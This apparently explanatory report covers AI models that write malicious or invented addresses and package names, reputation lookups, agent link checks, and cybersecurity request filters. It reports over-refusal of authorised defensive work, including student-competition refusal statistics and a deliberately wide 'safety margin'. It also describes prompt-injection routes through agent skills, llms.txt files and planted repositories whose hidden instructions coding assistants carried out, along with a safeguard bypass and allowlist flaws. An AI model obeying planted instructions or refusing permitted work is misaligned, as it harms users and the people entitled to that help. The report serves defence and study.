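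Training a filter on the public blocklists would have limited benefit. When the benchmark requests mentioned no known scam address, models wrote addresses at 1,853 malicious domains, only 748 of which were on the two original lists. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend extracting each address and checking it with detection services before the user sees the code. Web search is a weaker substitute, since it cut GPT-4o's failure rate on the benchmark only from 50% to 29%.

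### Login pages

Models also write wrong addresses for well-known companies. In a test Netcraft published in July 2025, researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login sites of 50 brands, wording the requests as a customer might. In one request, they posed as a user who had lost a bookmark and wanted the brand's login site.

The answers contained 97 different domains, and the right company owned 64 of them. Of the other 33 (34%), 28 were unregistered, parked (registered but not in use) or otherwise inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. None of the domains was a phishing site at the time, but an attacker could have registered the available ones and put up a copy of the real login page.

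SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* reported that a third of login links were inaccurate, and Netcraft wrote that more than one in three users could end up at the wrong site. The count doesn't support either statement, because it gives every distinct domain the same weight however often the model wrote it. If a model gave the right domain 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its distinct domains would be wrong but only 1% of its answers would be. A customer would want to know the share of answers that were wrong, but Netcraft didn't publish it.

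Models gave wrong addresses more often for regional banks and credit unions than for global companies. Netcraft attributes this to small brands appearing less often in training data. When the correct address is rare or absent in that data, the model generates one that follows the usual pattern for such addresses.

Netcraft also found a real case in which the AI search engine Perplexity, when asked for the Wells Fargo login page, put a fake page at the top of its answer, above the bank's real site. The fraudster had built the page with Google's free website service, so its address began with a genuine Google domain, and a check of who owned the domain would have found nothing suspicious.

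Brands could try to register every wrong domain before an attacker does, but Netcraft considers that impractical because models can always produce new variations.

### Package names that nobody owns

Like a web address, a package name usually goes to whoever registers it first. The main public package stores are PyPI, for Python code, and npm, for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither store reviews a first upload. An attacker can ask a model thousands of coding questions, note which packages in the answers don't exist, and upload malware under those names. A programmer who later follows the model's instructions to install one of those packages downloads the malware. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this technique *slopsquatting*.

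In a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

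An attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) cites a test in which researchers ran each prompt ten times, and 43% of the invented names appeared in every run.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The final version, from November 2026, checks every name against the live package registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented package.

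DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, scored 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models. The best commercial score has hardly changed, from 3.59% in 2024 to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest rate among the newer models. The newer models' true rates could be slightly higher, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

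Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as naming packages that don't exist. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name the store lists it under. Removing these miscounted cases and checking the live stores lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of all five models, although the package registries' rules block some of the names. When Churilov sent an earlier list to people who defend the registries, the security firm Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names on it. PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 names available.

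Attackers have registered few of the invented names. Churilov's list of shared names became public by mistake in April 2026 and stayed online for six months, which made it possible to check whether published names were more likely to be registered. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) were registered in that time. The published names were registered no more often than the rest, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm later removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using the names.

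The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware, even though the stores had removed those packages.

Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote it. This excludes names that the model guessed but someone had already claimed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, includes them. Half of the names those models made up already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Confirming that these packages exist would give false reassurance.

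### Agents that install what they name

A programmer who sees an unfamiliar package name can look it up before installing it. The programmer has less chance to do this when an AI agent, a system in which a model runs commands itself to carry out a task, also installs the package.

People were already careless about installing packages before agents became common. Aikido, a security company, recounts an experiment in which a researcher named Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name, huggingface-cli. People downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months, and Alibaba copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects. In January 2025, Google's AI Overview, which writes answers above the search results, suggested a malicious npm package whose name imitated the legitimate async-mutex, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

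A year later, an invented package name spread through instructions meant for agents. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that someone uploaded 47 AI-written "skills" to GitHub in October 2025. A skill is a file of plain-language instructions that teaches an agent a task. At least two told agents to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. Its name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the files until 237 projects contained the command.

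Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 and published an empty package. After the usual burst of automated scans on the first day, it kept getting one to four downloads a day. Eriksen thinks these came from agents following the instructions. Download counts can't prove that, but the copied command was available for agents to run, and an attacker could have registered the name just as easily.

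Agents also invent the names of skills. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 requests for a suitable skill to four models on their own and eight agents. They counted a name as invented only if it appeared in no skill registry and nowhere on GitHub. The share of invented names ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62% for an agent built on a small open model. These shares, like Netcraft's, count each distinct name once, so they don't give the chance that a particular recommendation is wrong.

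The systems invented more names in response to real questions from developer forums (43% on average) than to descriptions of skills known to exist (29%). Many of the forum questions had no matching skill, but the systems often supplied a name anyway. Nearly all of the systems could search the web, but searching helped little. A search for "visual-studio-code", for example, finds plenty of pages about the popular code editor, but none shows whether a skill with that name exists. When Yuan and colleagues asked a model to judge whether names were real, it did no better than chance.

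Newly popular projects cause a similar problem. Users often ask a coding assistant to download a GitHub project without naming the owner's account, so the model has to supply it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, report that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending projects. An attacker can see which projects are trending and register the accounts that models wrongly name in advance. In trials, six coding assistants fetched the researchers' planted project in between 7 and 20 of 20 attempts, and in 20% to 65% of all attempts they also carried out instructions hidden inside it.

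In August 2026 researchers showed that a company's own documentation can contain the bad name, so an agent that copies it correctly can still install the wrong package. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found such files on 120 domains pointing to names that nobody had claimed. They registered one, and within an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

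## Checking an address before giving it out

The software around a chatbot can look up an address after the model writes it and before the user sees it. The lookup retrieves what other people have recorded about the address, but it rarely reveals who controls it. Its value therefore depends on how soon somebody notices a malicious site and how widely that information is shared.

### The steps of a lookup

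The software first extracts every web address from the answer. This is easy in prose but harder in code, which can assemble an address from parts. One DeepSeek script in Chen and colleagues' audit kept the beginning of a Bitcoin mixer's address in one variable and added the rest when it made a request. The software can still find the domain there, but it would miss a domain that the program pieced together from fragments. It also has to follow shortened links to learn their real destination.

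The software then sends each address to one or more *reputation services*, which report whether it is on their lists of known malicious addresses. Sometimes there is no reply, because the service is down or the software has used up its quota. *SecureScan* (2026) describes a detection system of the same name that relies on VirusTotal, which combines about 90 security scanners. The paper reports that each VirusTotal query takes two to three seconds and that there is a daily limit.

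If no service flags the address, the software passes the answer on. If one does, the software can withhold the whole answer or replace only the address. Replacing only the address harms an honest user less when the flag is wrong, because they keep the rest of the answer. But this isn't enough if the rest is also dangerous. The trader's script, for example, would still have sent the wallet's private key to whatever address the trader filled in.

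### How Google Safe Browsing works

Google Safe Browsing provides the warnings about malicious sites in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Cohen (2025) explains in *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* that Google finds these sites by loading pages in virtual browsers and watching what the pages do. Outsiders can also report sites.

If browsers sent Google every address a person opened, Google would learn that person's browsing history. Storing every malicious address on every device would take too much memory. Safe Browsing avoids both problems with hashes. A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from a text, and it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same one. According to Google (2022), Chrome keeps a list of shortened hashes of malicious addresses, generally the first 4 bytes of each hash, and updates it about every 30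 minutes. When someone opens a page, Chrome hashes the address and looks for the first 4 bytes of that hash in the list.

Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion values, far fewer than the number of possible addresses, so a harmless address can match by coincidence. After a match, Chrome requests from Google the full 32-byte hashes that begin with those 4 bytes, and it warns the user only if one of them is identical to the address's own full hash.

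In 2024 Google added a real-time check to Chrome's standard protection. Google (2024) explained that most unsafe sites now existed for less than 10 minutes, while the list of unsafe sites on a user's device could be 30 to 60 minutes old. According to Chipp.in, Chrome first looks for the address in a stored list of safe sites. If it isn't there, Chrome encrypts a shortened hash of the address and sends it to a separate privacy server, which removes information that could identify the user and forwards the hash to Safe Browsing. The check delivers Google's verdict on a site sooner, but doesn't help Google reach that verdict faster.

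### Registration and package records

Public records can help with an address that isn't on any service's list. Domain registers show when a name was registered and sometimes who registered it. *From Past to Present* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for detecting malicious addresses, includes this information among the common warning signs, along with the server's location and reputation.

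A recent registration date is weak evidence of a scam, because every honest business has a new domain at some point. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček et al., 2026) describes an AI system that investigates suspected scam sites. One case was a fake backpack giveaway in the name of the retailer DICK'S Sporting Goods. The domain was new, but the system treated this only as a reason to look further. The site also had a valid security certificate, which shows that the connection is encrypted but not that the owner is honest.

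An older domain isn't necessarily safe either. According to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), phishing domains had existed for a median of 42 days and an average of 277 days when the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, listed them. A rule that distrusted only domains less than a month old would no longer have flagged more than half of them by then.

A package registry shows whether a name exists, who published it, and when each version appeared. Checking it catches a name that a model invented and nobody has claimed. If an attacker has already claimed the name, the publication date may still reveal the attack, since a standard tool should have been published long before. In the web3.js attack, only the tampered versions were new. A tool that waited a few days before accepting any new version would have avoided them but would also have delayed urgent security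 fixes.

### What a lookup is worth

An imperfect lookup can still do better than blocking every script. Take the 1,000 trading scripts again, with 40 malicious addresses among them, and count each missed harm as a loss of 100 and each false refusal as a loss of 1. Suppose a lookup catches 80% of the malicious addresses, wrongly flags 1% of the good ones and adds a loss of 0.05 per query. It misses 8 malicious addresses (800), turns away about 10 honest users (9.6) and adds 50 for the queries themselves. The total loss is about 860, compared with 960 for blocking every script.

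In general, let p be the base rate, d the share of malicious addresses that the lookup catches, f the share of good addresses that it wrongly flags and c the cost of a query. With H and B as the costs of a missed harm and a false refusal, the expected cost per script is:

p × (1 − d) × H + (1 − p) × f × B + c

In this example the result depends mostly on d, the lookup's detection rate. Each percentage point of detection improves the result by 40, and below about 77.5% it is better to block every script. This is because the filter should block when the chance that an address is malicious is above about 1%. At 80% detection, an address that the lookup has cleared still has a 0.8% chance of being malicious, just under that threshold. At 70% detection the chance would be about 1.2%, so the filter should block even cleared addresses and there would be no point in running the lookup.

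A lookup is more useful when combined with clues from the text. Blocking only the 60 addresses that look odd gives a total loss of 525, mainly because it misses 5 malicious ones that look ordinary. If the software also looks up the other 940 addresses and catches 4 of those 5, the loss falls to about 181.

| Rule for the 1,000 scripts | Missed harms | False refusals | Cost of queries | Total cost |
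|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 40 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Block all | 0 | 960 | 0 | 960 |
| Look up all, block those flagged | 8 | 9.6 | 50 | 860 |
| Block odd-looking addresses only | 5 | 25 | 0 | 525 |
| Block odd-looking addresses, look up the rest | 1 | 34.4 | 47 | 181 |

Reputation services may well be worse at catching malicious addresses that look ordinary than ones that look odd. But in this combination the lookup would be worthwhile if it caught more than about 11% of the ordinary-looking ones, which is much easier than catching 77.5%.

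The base rate determines how often a flag is right. With 40 malicious addresses in 1,000, the lookup flags 32 of them and about 10 good ones, so about 77% of its flags are right. If only 1 address in 1,000 were malicious, the lookup would still flag about 10 good ones, and about 7% of its flags would be right. Blocking a flagged address would still make sense, because 7% is well above the 1% threshold. Without clues from the text, a lookup with these figures is the best option when between about 0.08% and 4.5% of addresses are malicious. Below that range, passing every address is better, and above it, blocking every address is better.

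Tests often hide this effect because they contain a far larger share of scams than ordinary traffic does. About half the sites in Kaur and colleagues' test were scams, and their system wrongly flagged 47 of the 1,500 honest ones, or 3.1%. They then ran it in October 2026 on about 553,000 live websites from a public log of new security certificates. Fewer than 1% of these were scams, so a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would have produced about 17,000 false alarms and about 4,000 correct ones. The system actually raised 12 false alarms, probably because the researchers had picked honest test sites from the same lines of business as the scams, such as real lenders to compare with fake ones, and most websites are easier to tell apart from a scam.

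### Scams that are not on the lists

The 80% detection rate in the example is far too high for new scams. Kaur and colleagues' system found 4,042 scam sites during the October run, and the researchers confirmed each one by hand. They checked each site against four widely used protection services as soon as the system found it, and then repeatedly for seven days.

| Service | All scam sites, at discovery | All scam sites, within seven days | Sites that steal logins, at discovery | Other scams, at discovery |
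|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |

Together the four services flagged 27.5% of the sites at discovery. If a lookup in the trading-script example performed like this, a clean result would lower the chance that an address was malicious only from 4% to about 3%, so the filter should still block the address.

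The services were much better at detecting sites that steal login details than fake shops, employers and investment platforms, which often contain nothing that looks technically dangerous. Delays varied in the same way. Among the sites that Safe Browsing missed at first but listed within the week, the median wait was about 30 hours for fake banks, 78 hours for investment scams and 142 hours for home-improvement scams. The researchers had reported every site to all four services immediately, so listing may normally take longer.

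Even phishing sites are often blocklisted late in their lives. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains registered for abuse, notes that phishing attacks typically end within a day of the site appearing on a blocklist. Some blocklists are also much slower than others. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found that one public list, Phishunt.io, added domains a median of 931 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group did.

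These figures probably understate how well a lookup would work on addresses that language models write. A model often reproduces addresses from training data that is a year old or more, so detection services have had longer to find the malicious ones. Chen and colleagues' audit can't show whether this is true, because it could not count malicious addresses that all its detection services missed.

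### No match and conflicting verdicts

Tian and colleagues explain that software using a blocklist normally treats any address not on the list as safe. But an address may be missing either because someone inspected the site and found nothing wrong or because nobody has checked it. Links in scam text messages often haven't been checked. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of such messages posted on Reddit, found that VirusTotal had evaluated only a small fraction of their links. Shortened links were especially likely to escape detection.

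A lookup could return separate results for "listed as malicious", "checked recently and found clean" and "never checked". Software could then give out an address that was recently found clean, but leave a blank or look at the registration date if the address had never been checked. The right choice still depends on how often unchecked addresses are malicious, and most are harmless.

Different services can also give conflicting verdicts on the same address. *Anansi* (2026) checked 135 job-scam sites against several lists. VirusTotal flagged 29.6% of them, Safe Browsing 15.6%, MetaMask's list about 8% and PhishFort's none. The last two lists supplied the scam pages for Chen and colleagues' audit, so a list can be a good source of one type of scam and nearly useless for another. MetaMask's, for example, concentrates on cryptocurrency.

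Using several services usually helps if a missed harm is much worse than a false refusal. Suppose the trading scripts had the same kinds of malicious addresses as Kaur and colleagues' sample. Norton alone would catch about 20% of them, and all four services together would catch 27.5%, or about three more of the 40. Catching those three would reduce the total loss by about 300. If each service wrongly flagged a different 1% of good addresses, the extra false refusals would add about 29 to the loss and the extra queries 150. The total loss would still be lower with all four services than with Norton alone, though blocking every script would make it lower than either.

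Services copy from one another, so their agreement can look stronger than it is. In Chen and colleagues' example of a Bitcoin mixer, ChainPatrol flagged one version of the address only because it was on MetaMask's list, so the two matches reflect a single judgment. A mistaken listing of an honest site can spread from one list to others in the same way.

Checking many scanners through VirusTotal doesn't remove the problem. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and works out rules for finding the rest of the campaign. It found 77,391 addresses that were not in its original data, and no VirusTotal scanner flagged nearly 20% of them. Some of these may have been innocent sites. At least one scanner later flagged each of the rest, so a clean result at the time of discovery would often have been wrong.

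### Sites that hide, and sites that change

A malicious site can show an innocent page to anyone who seems to be checking it, a trick known as cloaking. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals use to build fake login pages. Of these, 600 (46%) blocked visitors from particular network addresses, including those of security companies, search engines and universities. A kit that imitated Bank of America, for example, showed such visitors a "404 Not Found" page. About 24% of the kits, including some of the same ones, looked up the visitor's internet provider and blocked visitors from certain providers or from any whose name contained words such as "University".

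A service that visits from a recognisable network may therefore record a dead page while customers see a fake bank site. But much of this cloaking is crude. The block lists in 126 kits were almost identical, so a checker could often avoid them by connecting from an ordinary home network, and 284 kits had no evasion. The kits date from 2020 to 2023, and Ousat and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed more sophisticated ones.

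More advanced sites wait for a mouse movement or a click before showing the fraudulent page. Cohen proposes inspecting the page with a small language model inside the user's own browser. The site would then receive a normal visit, and nobody would have to send the page to an outside company. But a model small enough to run there is less capable, and the user's computer has to run it.

An address can also turn malicious after an accurate check. Its owner may sell the domain or let it expire, or an attacker may break into the site. A fraudster can keep a site empty until the checks are over. Kaur and colleagues expected some scam sites to appear only after the owner had obtained a security certificate, so they kept revisiting inaccessible domains for up to seven days.

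A browser repeats its check each time someone opens a link, which limits the damage from an outdated verdict. A script usually contacts its addresses without going through the browser. If a user saves a script and runs it every morning, a check made when the chatbot wrote it would not catch a change in an address's ownership six months later. Catching the change would require another check when the script runs.

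### Asking a model to judge for itself

A model with a search tool can try to check an address itself instead of relying on a reputation service. In the test where web search cut GPT-4o's failure rate from 50.0% to 29.4%, Chen and colleagues also told the model to verify the addresses in its code and, if it found one unsafe, to return a short warning instead of the program.

GPT-4o still wrote malicious programs for 405 of the benchmark's 1,377 requests. It withheld 208 programs as unsafe, while the number of clean programs rose only from 688 to 764. Most of the improvement therefore came from withholding code rather than using better addresses. Chen and colleagues did not report how many of the 208 withheld programs would have been harmless.

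In some failures, the search found nothing relevant and GPT-4o used the address anyway. In others, the search results did not clearly identify the scam, or they did and GPT-4o still provided the code.

When someone searches for a little-known service, the best match is often the service's own website, followed by tutorials and forum posts about it. A fraudster can write all of these, as the people behind the fake Solana service did. If the scam is new, victims may not have posted complaints yet.

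A better check is to search for evidence that the fraudster doesn't control. Kaur and colleagues' system searches for a company's registration number, telephone number or distinctive phrases from its site. An official register might then show that the company doesn't exist, or the same phrases might turn up on other scam sites.

The system also tests what a site does, which can reveal warning signs that are not visible in the address. On the fake backpack giveaway, it let the countdown expire and found that the timer restarted. The names of the supposed previous winners led nowhere, and after a short survey the "free" prize required credit-card details.

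In Kaur and colleagues' test, the system missed 31 of 1,551 scam sites and took a median of 44 seconds per site. URLNet, an older program that checks only the address, caught 19% of the scams and classified 41% of all the test sites correctly, which is worse than chance. ScamFerret, an earlier system that uses GPT-4.1 but can't interact with pages, classified 79% correctly.

People also find it hard to recognise scam sites quickly. Two researchers with experience of scam sites spent up to two minutes on each of 60 scams and recognised 37 of them. They judged 10 to be honest and were unsure about the other 13. Telling ordinary users to check a link for themselves is therefore unlikely to protect them reliably.

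If investigation worked as well on the 1,000 trading scripts as on the test sites, its errors would count as about 110 false refusals. Investigating every script would then be better than blocking them all as long as each investigation counted as less than about 0.85 of a false refusal, which is 17 times the weight assumed for a simple lookup. But investigation might work less well on the scripts, because the test sites had pages to explore, while a visitor may find almost nothing at an address that only receives data from a program.

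Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show that a lookup is always better than a model's judgment. Sending the 405 malicious programs to the study's three detection services would have caught every one, but only because those services had defined which programs counted as malicious. A lookup is quick and works well for known scams, but a trained investigator can find new ones. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do better with the same instruction.

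### Link checks in assistants and agents

Chen and colleagues knew of no production model that ran the address check they consider necessary. Google had already introduced something similar for its Gemini assistant. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini uses Safe Browsing to detect unsafe links. When a user asks for a summary of an email thread that contains one, Gemini replaces the link with the words "suspicious link removed".

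Google built this check mainly to counter *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for a model in material the model will process, such as an email. Google's examples involve links from a user's emails and documents, and the company does not say whether the check also covers addresses that Gemini writes into code. It describes the feature only for the Gemini app and Google's office software, so developers who build their own products on a Gemini model may have to add a check themselves.

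OpenAI checks links for a different purpose, which is to stop agents from leaking private information. An attacker can trick an agent into opening a URL with private information, such as the user's email address, added to the end. The attacker's server records the full URL, including that information, even if the agent writes nothing suspicious in the chat.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a way to stop an agent from leaking a user's private data through the web addresses it opens. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, indexes public web addresses. The agent may automatically open an address only if that exact address is in the index, since the crawler could not have found one that contained such data. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to go ahead.

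OpenAI's check stops any address the crawler hasn't seen, whereas a blocklist lets an address through unless someone has reported it. But a public page can still be fraudulent. The fake Solana service's public documentation would have passed if the crawler had visited it. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it also covers pages that the company's Atlas browser opens, and searches and page visits by Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web. If the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either asks the user to approve it or blocks it.

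OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites but decided this was not enough. Many trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first domain may miss the real destination. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about legitimate sites, and users might learn to ignore the warnings.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks a domain with one of the company's servers before fetching a page from it, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025). It has also had a list of trusted domains that it could open without asking the user. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-24052* describes a flaw in an early version, which checked only whether an address began with a trusted name. Anyone who owned example.com could create modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, and the agent would treat it as the trusted site modelcontextprotocol.io. Anthropic fixed this by changing how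 the agent compared names.

The other flaw was that Claude Code trusted all of huggingface.co, a genuine site where anyone can publish AI models. Miggo's *CVE-2026-54316* explains that an attacker who had planted instructions in the agent's input could make it request particular files from the attacker's pages there. Hugging Face counts each request as a download, so the attacker could encode stolen data in the download counts. Checking only the domain can't distinguish an attacker's page from a legitimate one on the same site.

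*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that writes reports from web sources and uses a guard model to check each source's address, title and content. If the guard model classifies a source as malicious, it labels the source and gives it the lowest possible score. The model that writes the report still receives the source with its label, so the check protects readers only if that model acts on the label.

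The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe apply when an agent opens a page. They don't cover a script that a user copies out of the chat and runs at home, as the trader did in 2024.

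## Security requests judged by their wording

Whether a security request is harmful often depends on whether the work is authorised, which no blocklist or domain register records. Models and filters have therefore had to judge a request by its phrasing, what it asks for and which target it names.

### Why defenders need attack code

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner didn't intend, such as opening private files. Attackers use exploits to break in, and defenders use them to find out which flaws are dangerous. A flaw that looks serious in the code may be impossible to reach from outside, while several minor flaws may together let an attacker in. After a repair, defenders can rerun the exploit to confirm that it no longer works.

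Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, tried Anthropic's Mythos model on critical parts of its own infrastructure. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the model could combine minor flaws and write code to test whether they were exploitable. That code would have been just as useful to someone planning to break into Cloudflare.

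Many companies also hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's agreement and report how they got in. A tester and an intruder may ask a model in the same words for code that gets past the same login page, and nothing in the request or the code shows which of them has permission. Even a tester's permission may cover one server but not the one next to it, and it may end when the contract does.

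### Anthropic's four categories

After Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories into which its filters sort cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining extra privileges inside a system | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
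| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Writing secure code, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading security software. It still blocks them, and sets a very low threshold for doing so, because they help attackers far more than defenders and can do great harm.

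Whether work in the high-risk category is harmful depends on facts the model cannot see. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work here differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

Anthropic uses a different outside fact to decide which software flaws Fable 5 should look for, which is what other companies' models can do. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many available models could also find, since defenders benefit from fixing them, but not flaws that only top experts would normally discover. Anthropic can check this by testing those models, though the answer changes as they improve. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software. A model that could find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but finding it now adds nothing because every scanner detects it.

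### The safety margin

Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests the "safety margin", and they overlap considerably with low-risk dual use. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's main reasons for a wider margin are that it lets fewer harmful requests through and that it limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only something inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic knew the false refusals would frustrate users but accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

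Security practitioners complained about Fable 5's safeguards almost immediately. The model came out on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Dozens of experts signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that they also described the safeguards as notoriously oversensitive. The letter said the safeguards had become "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", when people found that the model would not do basic defensive tasks.

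Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read research on the reported bypass, gave a similar account. Fable 5 at first refused to review code with known flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to get it to produce scripts that tested whether the repairs worked. Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. The government had treated it as a national security matter.

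Anthropic largely agreed with Moussouris about the risk. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and said it would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The safeguards now also covered work that Anthropic itself considered routine defence. Even before this, Anthropic had acknowledged that many users found them too broad.

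Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The filters still block penetration testing and exploit writing, but organisations can apply to use Mythos for this work through a verification programme.

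### Requests from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges in which these students asked a language model for help. The requests are unusual because everyone who made them had permission. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

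The researchers counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of requests. Claude refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%). Refusal rates also varied with the wording of the request. The researchers searched for 11 terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and for signs of authorisation, such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders in an exercise.

| Feature of the request | Refusal rate with it | Refusal rate without it |
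|---|---|---|
| Attack-related term | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Sign of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Sign of authorisation, among requests with an attack-related term | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The 50% refusal rate is the most striking figure but also the least reliable. The published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both an attack-related term and a sign of authorisation, and that about five of those were refused.

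The requests with and without attack-related terms were different requests from different moments in the competition, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as equivalent in meaning. Students who wrote "payload" may also have been asking for riskier things. To test the effect of authorisation more directly, the researchers had a model rewrite refused requests without the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall could be due to chance, since a model may refuse a request once and answer the identical request the next time.

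Refusals were most common for work that defenders urgently need during an attack. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems (closing off ways to attack them), 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing flaws and zero for analysing logs.

These rates come from a crude detector that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". An answer that helped a student isolate a potentially malicious file would count as a refusal, which probably inflated the rate for malware analysis in particular. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the detector had flagged 50%. Their labels matched the detector's on 80% of the answers, so about a third of the answers it flagged were not refusals.

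The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in subject matter, as defensive work often does, rather than simply reacting to forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. Each program's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only the attack-related terms and signs of authorisation scored 0.57, while one that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's overall meaning, scored 0.83.

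### What a claim of permission is worth

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, because attackers often make such claims falsely. Whether it is reasonable to treat such a claim as suspicious depends on how often attackers and defenders each make one.

Suppose that 1% of the people asking for security help are attackers, and that half of the attackers and 6% of the honest defenders (roughly the share in the competition) claim authorisation. About 8% of the requests that claim authorisation would then come from attackers, compared with about 0.5% of those that don't. A filter that refuses any request with more than a 1% chance of coming from an attacker would refuse people who say they have permission and answer those who don't mention it. But attackers could respond by dropping the claim, which would make it less suspicious.

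The competition included no requests from attackers, so it can't show whether these numbers are realistic. It shows that refusals denied help to honest students, but not how much harm such refusals prevent elsewhere.

### Targets judged by their address

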